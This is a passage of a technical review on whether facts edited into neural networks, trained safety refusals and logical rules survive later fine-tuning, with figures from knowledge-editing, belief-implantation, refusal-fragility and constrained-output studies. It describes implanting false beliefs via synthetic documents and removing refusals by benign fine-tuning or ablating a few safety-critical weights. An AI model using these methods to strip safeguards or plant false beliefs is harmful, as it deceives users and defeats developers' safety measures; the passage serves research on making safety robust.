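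Some edits that seem to survive fine-tuning may be guesses. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano". One model was edited to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. It answered "United States" after the edit, and "English" only after fine-tuning on unrelated questions. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had removed other, conflicting edits. A general tendency to give common answers could produce the same result. Asking an unedited model the same questions after identical fine-tuning would test for this.

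### Why an edit decays when nothing contradicts it

Fine-tuning can change a layer's value for a subject by altering the matrix or by altering the key. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* separates the two, and with W and k before training and W′ and k′ after it, the split is

$$W'k' - Wk = (W' - W)\,k + W'\,(k' - k).$$

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) calls the last term key drift. It can be large even if the layer's own weights never change, because updating any earlier layer changes the keys that later layers receive.

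The miniature layer shows both effects. Suppose the fine-tuning text never mentions the Space Needle but produces the key (0.8, 0.6), and training has to raise the value for that key by 1. The smallest change that does this adds (0.8, 0.6) to the matrix, which also raises the Space Needle's value by 0.8, from −2 to −1.2. After three such changes, the answer is Seattle again. All facts in the layer share the same weights, so training on text about another subject can shift a fact's value whenever their keys overlap.

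Suppose instead that the edited matrix stays at (−2, 2), but training in earlier layers moves the Space Needle's key from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The value becomes −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4, so the edit has failed even though none of the edited weights changed. With the original matrix (2, 2), the same shift would have given 2.8, which still means Seattle. The original fact survives because the neighbouring key leads to the same answer, while the edit reversed the answer in only one direction. Wen and Zhang propose a similar explanation for real models, in which training on many phrasings makes genuine knowledge robust, whereas an edit depends on a few layers or a single phrasing.

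Changing one layer affects the activations in all the layers after it, so MEMIT has to allow for key drift during its own edits. It edits the layers in order and measures the keys again after each one, but later fine-tuning includes no such correction.

Experiments that fine-tune only some layers should show which effect matters more. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers beyond a certain depth. More edits survived when fine-tuning started at a later layer. When they trained only the layers after the fortieth, edited facts lasted as well as genuine ones. The keys can't drift in this design because the layers before the edit don't change. Wen and Zhang also put edits in layer 10 and trained five neighbouring layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five were centred on layer 10, which suggests that changes to the edited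 matrix do more harm than changes elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues report, by contrast, that training only the layers without edits removed more edits than training all of them. Their figures for this claim have a problem. These are success rates in per cent for AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one:

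| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All, as given in this comparison | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| All, as given for Llama 2 with DoRA in the main results | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Other layers only | 72.0 | 60.3 |

The figures 98.0 and 90.6 match the main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, so they probably belong to the wrong model. With the Llama 2 figures in their place, training all layers removes the most edits and training only the unedited layers removes the fewest, though even that saved few edits. A model with no preference between the two answers would score 50 per cent, and the unedited model scored 20. The unedited layers presumably include some that come before the edited ones, so key drift may explain the contrast with Wen and Zhang's threshold experiment. Freezing the edited layers is therefore not enough to preserve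 the edits if earlier layers can still change.

Key drift may also be why AlphaEdit's edits were often the more fragile, because AlphaEdit may have to make its changes unusually strong. If only a tenth of a subject's key lies in the permitted directions, the change there must be ten times as large to produce the same value, and a small shift of the key then has ten times the effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because ordinary text doesn't depend on them. But text that doesn't use a direction produces no gradient along it, as with the single weight with k = 0, so plain gradient descent wouldn't change such an edit. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

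### Edits that were shallow from the start

A model can give the edited answer to an edit's own test question even if the edit affects nothing else the model does. It would then fail a harder question asked after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning wouldn't have caused the failure. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of weakness in Llama 3.3 70B using 24 false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive instruction in the prompt and with fine-tuning on about 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

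The indirect tests gave the model tasks that involved the temperature without asking for it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakery kitchens, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the instruction or trained on the documents generally used the false fact in these tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't, even though the editing covered each claim in a detailed description of the fact.

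The document-trained models also still treated most of the false facts as true when Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had contained something false, or when another model argued with them for four turns. The prompt instruction often failed under the same challenges. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to the document-trained models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short answer with another. Slocum and colleagues had to cut a story of several paragraphs into single claims. Short claims lost their context, while long ones made the key less distinct. More rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. Variety mattered more with synthetic documents. When the total was fixed at 40,000, a wider range of documents barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones.

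*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) suggests why some edits are shallow. ROME's search for a new value can succeed by changing how strongly later layers attend to the subject, which hard-codes the answer instead of connecting it with other knowledge. When this change in attention was blocked, easy facts could still be edited, but edits to difficult facts succeeded considerably less often.

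Document training also has limits. One model was trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It succeeded for most of the falsehoods and failed only on the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events.

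If Wen and Zhang are right that varied phrasing protects genuine facts, facts learned from synthetic documents should also last longer under fine-tuning than edited facts. To test this, researchers could insert the same facts by both methods, fine-tune both models on the same unrelated text, and repeat the direct and indirect questions at intervals.

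## Safety behaviour trained into language models

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Gradient descent, rather than a person, determines which weights change. Refusals therefore test the question about inserted rules only by analogy, because there is no written rule to compare the outputs with and nobody knows in advance which weights to watch. As with inserted rules, though, a developer first puts a behaviour into the weights, and somebody else then trains those weights on unrelated data.

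### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the loss in two chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and Llama also on LLaVA-Instruct, which concerns images. Each run made a single pass through the data. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst rating:

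| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

The damage varied by type of request, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected, so the loss in one category can be much larger than the average. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Das and colleagues found that the same two settings erase the influence of a network's starting weights. More passes through the data did not always raise the rate further, and Qi and colleagues think this is because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. The rate therefore depends on both a model's readiness to comply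 and its ability to do so.

Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 31.8 per cent to 21.8 per cent, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples brought no measurable further improvement, with a rate of 22.1 per cent.

More recent measurements show that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the training data do not resemble general instructions. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters the usual safety training and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled nearly quadrupled, to 38.8 per cent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after low-rank fine-tuning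 on GSM8K, though smaller ones than after training on harmful examples. These models are all small by current standards, and the size of the effect may differ in the largest ones.

How much safety behaviour a model appears to lose in fine-tuning also depends on what is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one classifier to judge whether replies were harmful and another to judge whether the model had complied. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common than harm, because models often gave a safe answer without refusing. A fall in refusals can therefore overstate the rise in harmful answers. The two measures agreed better for larger models. The paper suggests this may be because small models write less coherent replies, which are harder to judge.

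### Freezing the weights behind refusals

If a small group of weights produced the refusals, a developer could freeze that group and leave the rest open to training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this with Llama2-7B-chat. To find the weights, they took harmful requests together with the model's own refusals and gave each weight an importance score:

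$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

The score estimates how much the loss on a refusal would change if the weight were zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. The score alone was too crude because many of the top-scoring weights were needed for everything the model did. Switching those off cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Wei and colleagues therefore calculated the same score on harmless instructions and removed from the list every weight that also ranked high on those.

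The remaining weights made up less than 3 per cent of the total. When they were switched off in an ablation test, the model fulfilled over 90 per cent of the harmful test requests, compared with none before, while its general accuracy stayed above 0.5.

For the freezing experiment they fixed a much larger share, up to two thirds of the model, starting with the weights most important for safety. They then fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil:

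| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped when there were only ten examples and made almost no difference with more. The figures are far above the 16 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured in the same model after a full pass through Alpaca. Scoring probably explains part of the gap, since Wei and colleagues counted a request as successful whenever the reply lacked a typical refusal phrase. Their training settings may also have differed.

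They suspect that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights, but they did not test this. The importance score gives a reason to expect it. A weight of zero always scores zero, however steep its slope, so the method can't identify weights that do nothing now but could have a large effect after a little training. In the small network from the earlier example of freezing, the method could select the rule's weights v and w but never the bypass u, which starts at zero and can cancel the rule.

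Changes to unfrozen weights in earlier layers may also have altered the inputs to the frozen weights, as can happen when edited facts decay. Recording the activations that reach the frozen weights on harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning, could distinguish the two explanations. If these activations stay the same and the refusals still vanish, the fine-tuned model is bypassing the frozen weights.

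*RefusalGuard* offers a different partial remedy, a method meant to preserve the model's geometry, roughly the arrangement of its internal activations. In fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems, it kept much more of the safety behaviour than ordinary low-rank fine-tuning did. The method can reduce performance on the task being trained. In the paper's harsher setting, which also included harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.5 per cent of the maths problems with the method and 72.5 per cent without it.

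### Why so little training is enough

One explanation for the weakness is that safety training changes, at best, the first few tokens a model produces, which is how Maini and colleagues summarise later work led by Qi. Wei and colleagues note that an opening such as "Sure" or "I am sorry" strongly influences the rest of the reply.

Refusals are much harder to remove by fine-tuning if the model can start one at any point in its reply. Suppose that a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time and then continues as it began. Fine-tuning only has to lower that figure to 50 per cent for the model to comply with half of all harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data pushes in that direction because its answers hardly ever start with a refusal. Now suppose that the model could also break off later, with a one in five chance at each of ten sentences. If the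 same fine-tuning left those later chances unchanged, the model would give a complete answer to only about 5 per cent of harmful requests (half of 0.8 to the tenth power).

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side that routes requests to refusals, and that this explains both why safety behaviour is fragile and why it is easily recovered. If so, the model may still recognise a harmful request after it has stopped refusing, much as the models of Luo and colleagues still represented grammar rules that they no longer followed in their output. The loss would then be closer to disuse than to overwriting. This is compatible with the explanation about first words, since the routing could take effect when the model chooses how to begin its response.

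*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the more ambitious claim that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to move them back toward their behaviour after pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The paper treats prediction as compression, because better predictions shorten the stored text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

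Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller set of safety data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, their theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so if the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little further training should harm predictions on the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it harms predictions on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

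However, the theorem describes a model trained on all three data sets as a single pool. In practice the fine-tuning data comes last, and under gradient descent the latest data can outweigh everything before it, as in the one-weight example. The theorem also needs an assumption about how probability is distributed within each data set, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. Even if refusals deteriorate faster than general language ability, the model may not return to its earlier behaviour.

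Their experiments are suggestive but have a similar gap. In one, they saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on another's outputs. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse, though the two losses were sometimes as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. This may just be because the earlier copies produced text that is easier to predict.

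In another experiment, the researchers trained language models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The scores of models with more positive training fell faster and ended lower, and the pattern was similar for safe and unsafe conversations. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But training on negative reviews should make a model's reviews more negative anyway, so the experiment can't separate a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning. The scores measured how positive or safe the replies were, not how close they were to the original model's. Training on unrelated data would be a cleaner test. Research on edited facts gives some reason to doubt that the original behaviour would return, because when fine-tuning on unrelated text erased an edited fact, the old answer often did not come back. Some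 unwanted behaviours that researchers had trained into language models also survived later safety training, so whether a behaviour persists does not depend on whether developers want to keep it.

The results of Maini and colleagues fit the claim better than these experiments do, although they weren't designed to test it. Before any safety training, their ordinary model complied with 44 per cent of harmful prompts. Safety training lowered the rate, and training on maths problems then raised it to 38.8 per cent. A second model, whose pretraining had included safety material, started at 11 per cent, and its rate rose only slightly after training on the same maths problems. The comparison is rough, because the models continued a text in the first test and answered a request in the later ones. But it suggests that changing the behaviour a model would return to is a practical approach.

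### Safety material during pretraining

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and changed the pretraining data step by step. Another model rewrote moderately harmful passages so that they explained the risks or the history. The worst passages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and later also articles that draw a moral lesson. Every version then received much the same instruction and safety training, followed by GSM8K:

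| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harm tags | about 8% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model must encounter such text to learn how to respond to it. The refusals and the moral lessons, by contrast, each lowered the rate by at least five points.

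The tags in the last row are special markers scattered through harmful passages during pretraining, at about 5 per cent of positions. When the researchers introduced the tags only during later fine-tuning, the rate after GSM8K was about 30 per cent. This favours adding the tags early, but early tagging also involved far more tagged text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The system can also use the tags while writing a reply. It calculates how likely a tag is to come next, drops the half of the candidate continuations where a tag is most likely, and chooses among the rest. If the 8 per cent includes this search, some of the protection comes from a check during generation, which is more like an external classifier than a behaviour stored in the model's weights.

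The evidence covers one model size and one fine-tuning set. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the general approach. It found that adding synthetic texts to the pretraining mixture improved the model's initial alignment and complemented later safety training, with only a marginal effect on general abilities. However, better initial alignment does not show that the alignment survives fine-tuning, and the GSM8K figures are more direct evidence of survival.

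### Knowledge left out of pretraining

Some safety requirements concern what a model knows more than how it responds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the data. The milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

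On multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered model scored 43.6 per cent and the mildly filtered one 33.9 per cent. In a format where the model can't compare the answers, filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 45.7 to 44.7 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject didn't change. For comparison, they also tested circuit breaking, which trains an existing model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly lost its effect under the same fine-tuning. Circuit breaking probably leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, much as the compiled networks of Jain and colleagues kept their hidden skills, so training can uncover it again. A filtered model has much less to uncover,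 and ordinary articles don't supply the missing facts. Even 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens about the subject only partly restored the knowledge.

Keeping knowledge out of a model was also easier than teaching it a false belief. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the last stage of pretraining. This did not reliably improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better, and that passages rewritten one at a time did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had more success teaching false beliefs with large and varied sets of documents.

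Filtering protects only against what a model would have to remember. When the filtered models were given a passage containing the answer, they used it well. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complemented each other. The models had no chat training, and the questions test background knowledge, so the results don't show how a deployed assistant would behave.

Filtering pretraining data also does little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the small models from *Safety Pretraining*, and the one trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples than the one trained on unfiltered data. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for propensities such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. A model needs no particular fact to agree to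 a request, and it can learn to agree from almost any collection of helpful answers.

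## The same requirement in the loss or at the output

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals because they depended entirely on trainable weights. A designer can also put a requirement in the loss, so that training keeps pushing the network towards it, or enforce it with a fixed calculation after the network's last layer.

### One rule in three positions

Suppose a network labels traffic lights and has one output for "red" (A) and another for "green" (B). It gives them the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the rule is "never A and B together".

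To put the rule in the weights, the designer adds an inhibitory link of weight −8 from the unit for A to the unit for B. If the image gives B a net input of 3, B's output is 0.95 without the link. With $p_A = 0.9$, the link subtracts 7.2 and the output falls to 0.015. Training may weaken the link, but it can also override the rule by raising B's other inputs while the link stays the same. A net input of 10 from the image would bring the output back to 0.94.

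*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) puts logical rules in the loss. For this rule the added term is

$$L = -\ln(1 - p_A\, p_B),$$

where $p_A p_B$ is the chance of drawing both labels if each is an independent draw. The term is 1.66 when both probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01 when both are 0.1. Its slope with respect to $p_A$ falls from 4.7 to 0.1 between those two points, so the pressure fades as the network comes closer to obeying. It never reaches zero while both probabilities are positive.

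Training has to balance this term against the ordinary error. Suppose that some images are so blurred that half of those that look alike show a red light and half a green one. Ordinary cross-entropy then gives both labels a probability of 0.5, which is correct. If the semantic loss has weight λ, the best value for both becomes the solution of

$$(2 + 2\lambda)\,p^2 + p - 1 = 0,$$

which is 0.39 for λ = 1 and 0.19 for λ = 10. The network obeys the rule better, but now its outputs wrongly suggest that the light is probably neither red nor green. The term also acts only on the images used in training, and nothing enforces the rule on a new one.

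At the output, a fixed step can replace $p_B$ by

$$\min(p_B,\; 1 - p_A).$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, this lowers $p_B$ to 0.1. The two can't add up to more than 1, so they can never both exceed 0.5, whatever the weights are. But the guarantee depends on the threshold. If the system counts every label above 0.3 as predicted, then $p_A = 0.6$ and a corrected $p_B$ of 0.4 still break the rule. The formula also always favours A, even when the network gives B a much higher probability. A projection, which moves the outputs to the nearest permitted point, instead subtracts half of the excess over 1 from each, so 0.6 and 0.99 become 0.305 and 0.695.

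### Driving scenes with 243 rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, compared rules in the loss with rules at the output. They used 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which every road user and traffic light has a box with some of 41 labels. They wrote 243 rules and kept only those that held for every labelled box, so the training data never contradicted them. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels, as in the traffic-light example. Others are longer, such as one requiring anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

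Six video detectors trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of their predictions, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. A typical prediction broke about two rules. A prediction with no labels would break the same number, because every box must have an agent label and most must have a location label. Many of the violations may therefore be missing labels rather than contradictions.

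For the version in the loss, the researchers added the penalty

$$\alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big),$$

where $t(r_i)$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the outputs satisfy rule $r_i$. They tried three definitions of this degree from fuzzy logic, a form of logic with values between true and false. For "never A and B together", these are:

| Definition | Degree of satisfaction | Both 0.9 | Both 0.4 | Both 0.1 |
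|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $1 - p_A p_B$ | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Gödel | $\max(1 - p_A,\, 1 - p_B)$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(2 - p_A - p_B,\, 1)$ | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The Łukasiewicz version stops changing the probabilities once they add up to 1 or less, so it would leave the two 0.5 values for the blurred lights as they are.

In the output version, a solver searched for the set of label switches that satisfied every rule with the lowest total penalty. One variant gave every switch the same penalty. Another multiplied the detector's usual precision on that label by its confidence in that case. If a detector gives red 0.9 and green 0.6, its usual precision is 0.5 for both, and the rules allow only one of them, dropping red has a penalty of 0.45 and dropping green 0.30, so the solver drops green. With equal penalties, it might drop either.

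The accuracy score below is the mean average precision over all labels, where 100 is perfect, and each figure is an average over the six detectors:

| Treatment | Predictions that break a rule | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the rules | over 90% | 29.57 |
| Łukasiewicz penalty in the loss | no significant reduction | 30.25 |
| Output correction, equal costs | none | 29.30 |
| Output correction, weighted costs | none | 29.64 |
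| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted correction | none | 30.35 |

Adding the rules to the loss made the labels slightly more accurate but hardly more consistent with the rules. Output correction removed every violation and left accuracy about the same, or slightly lower when all label changes were weighted equally, because a correction can drop the right label and keep the wrong one. Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each method, so a difference of 0.07 means little. Using both methods gave the best average.

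Putting the requirement in the loss is most useful when labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on the same videos with different shares of the labels. With 20 per cent of the labels, the Gödel penalty raised the accuracy score from 26.8 to 30.8. With all of them, it lowered the score from 33.4 to 32.2, while the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it to 34.4. A logical penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled video. However, they estimate that computing it the standard way for every candidate box would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, which they reduced to less than 25.

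All of these rules concern the labels, not the street. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely, there is no box to violate a rule, so an output layer leaves the prediction unchanged. It would also leave a cyclist labelled as a moving car. Having no violations is therefore limited evidence of safety. A link in the weights or a penalty on the same labels would miss the same errors, so this isn't a reason to prefer either over an output layer.

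### Output layers with proofs

The solver in ROAD-R worked outside the network. More recent output layers are differentiable, so designers can also use them during training. *HardNet* (2024) proves that adding its layer doesn't reduce what the network can represent. According to the summary in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), networks that can approximate every continuous function can, with the layer added, approximate every continuous function that obeys the constraints.

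The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand convergence less well when such a layer changes the output a lot. For curved constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) proves that its repeated small corrections can make the remaining violation as small as one likes under certain regularity conditions.

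Logical rules over many labels are harder, because correcting one label can create a conflict with another. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) solves this in two stages. Before training, a program derives from the rules which values each label can take, given the values of the earlier labels. The layer then goes through the labels in order. It keeps the network's most probable value if that value is permitted. Otherwise, it shifts probability until the most probable permitted value has the highest probability of all. Suppose the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but only yellow is permitted. The layer replaces 0.3 and 0.5 with values near their average, 0.405 and 0.395, which makes yellow the most probable. The first stage ensures that the layer never reaches a label with no permitted value, and a proof covers every input, network and label order.

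They tested the layer on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a network must find the cheapest route from one corner to the other. A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and ends at the goal. The figures are percentages:

| Network | 12 × 12 map: valid | Cheapest | 30 × 30 map: valid | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Layer added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
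| Layer in training and in use | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| Layer in training, then removed | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

On the larger map, every route was valid, but only one in eight was the cheapest. The layer guarantees only that routes follow the rules, and these rules don't cover cost.

Three earlier exact methods exceeded the time limit of five seconds per training example on the larger map. CASPER avoids this partly by using a quick formula for the corrected probabilities, which selects the same labels as the exact projection. In a task of adding 256 handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 62 seconds with the formula and 815 with a general-purpose optimiser. In the worst case, however, the preparation time still grows exponentially with the number of labels that depend on one another.

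### Does the network learn the rule?

The last row of the table is for a network that was trained with the output layer and then tested without it. It broke the rules about as often as a network that had never had the layer. An output layer can therefore hide that a network hasn't learned a rule, which matters if somebody later removes the layer or uses the network's internal values for another purpose.

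The traffic-light formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the light is red and the network outputs $p_A = 0.8$ for red and $p_B = 0.7$ for green. The layer lowers the output for green to $1 - p_A = 0.2$. The remaining error on green is $-\ln(1 - 0.2)$, which equals $-\ln p_A$ and doesn't contain $p_B$. Training raises $p_A$ and leaves $p_B$ at 0.7, so without the layer the network would still predict both colours.

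Konathala and colleagues prove that their layer also blocks part of the gradient. They restore it by penalizing the distance between the network's original output and the corrected one. The penalty raised the share of cheapest routes by about one point on each map, which is close to the variation between runs. Their full method includes the penalty, so the last row suggests that the penalty wasn't enough to teach the network the rule.

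Training through a layer can even push an output in the wrong direction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, work through a case with two labels, one of which implies the other. Take "stomach", which implies "gastrointestinal system", in a medical image. The layer sets

$$\text{system} = \max(h_{\text{system}},\, h_{\text{stomach}}),$$

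where h is the network's own output. Suppose that the image shows the system but not the stomach, and the network gives the system 0.1 and the stomach 0.3. The layer raises the system to 0.3. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the slope for the stomach is 1.4 from its own error and −3.3 from the system's, a total of −1.9. Gradient descent therefore raises the stomach's output, although there is no stomach in the image, and does nothing to the system's.

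They modify the loss so that, when the system is present, the stomach's output counts towards the system's only if the stomach is present too. The slopes become 1.4 for the stomach and −10 for the system, so training lowers the stomach's output and raises the system's. With the layer and the modified loss together, their networks outperformed the leading earlier methods on 20 hierarchical benchmarks. *GHiML* (2026), which applies the method to images of the sea floor, also states that the layer isn't sufficient without the modified loss.

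There is other evidence that training with a layer can help accuracy. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) collects results from three applications. The layer improved the score for predicting gene functions from 0.225 to 0.241, for driving scenes from 0.288 to 0.303, and for generating artificial data tables from 0.430 to 0.458. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the layer itself trainable, because corrections added only after training may give worse results than joint training.

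A test on artificial tasks was less favourable. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated random rules and data that obey them. They compared an ordinary network with the same network plus a trainable layer, from the system that Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues describe in *CCN+*, and with a solver that repairs the output by changing as few labels as possible. They also tested a sequential model, which predicts the labels one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account. It never sees the rules. The middle columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

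| Rules per label | Ordinary network breaks a rule | CCN+ layer | Solver repair | Sequential model | Sequential model breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 0.0% |

The changes for the CCN+ layer are about as large as their standard errors, so the layer probably made little difference. In a separate test, its effect was +0.8 points with 80 training examples and −1.3 with 16,000. Solver repair helped here, whereas the similar correction with equal costs slightly hurt results on the driving videos. The data may partly explain the difference, since the generator can make examples obey the rules by changing as few labels as possible. Where it did so, the solver repeated a step that had produced the correct answers.

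The sequential model's success suggests that ordinary networks break rules partly because they predict each label separately. For a blurred traffic light, a sequential model can choose red half the time and, when it does, give green a probability near zero, so it needs no penalty or correction. But a violation rate of 0.0 per cent on test data doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rules on new data. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with solver repair.

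### Obeying a rule with the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy "never A and B together" by never predicting one of them, such as a green light. The semantic loss is then exactly zero. Labelled examples of green lights would prevent this. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for rules of the form "P implies Q", which a network can satisfy by always predicting that P is false, without learning what Q means. The risk is greatest when there are few labels and the rules provide most of the training signal, which is also when logical losses are most attractive.

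In a reasoning shortcut, a network satisfies the rules with concepts that don't mean what the designer intended. Suppose a car must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the training data are labelled only with the correct decision, stop or go. A network that labels red lights as pedestrians and vice versa still makes the right decision every time. The loss is as low as possible, and an output layer that enforces the rule has nothing to correct. The mistake matters only when another rule uses one of the concepts alone, such as "sound the horn if there is a pedestrian".

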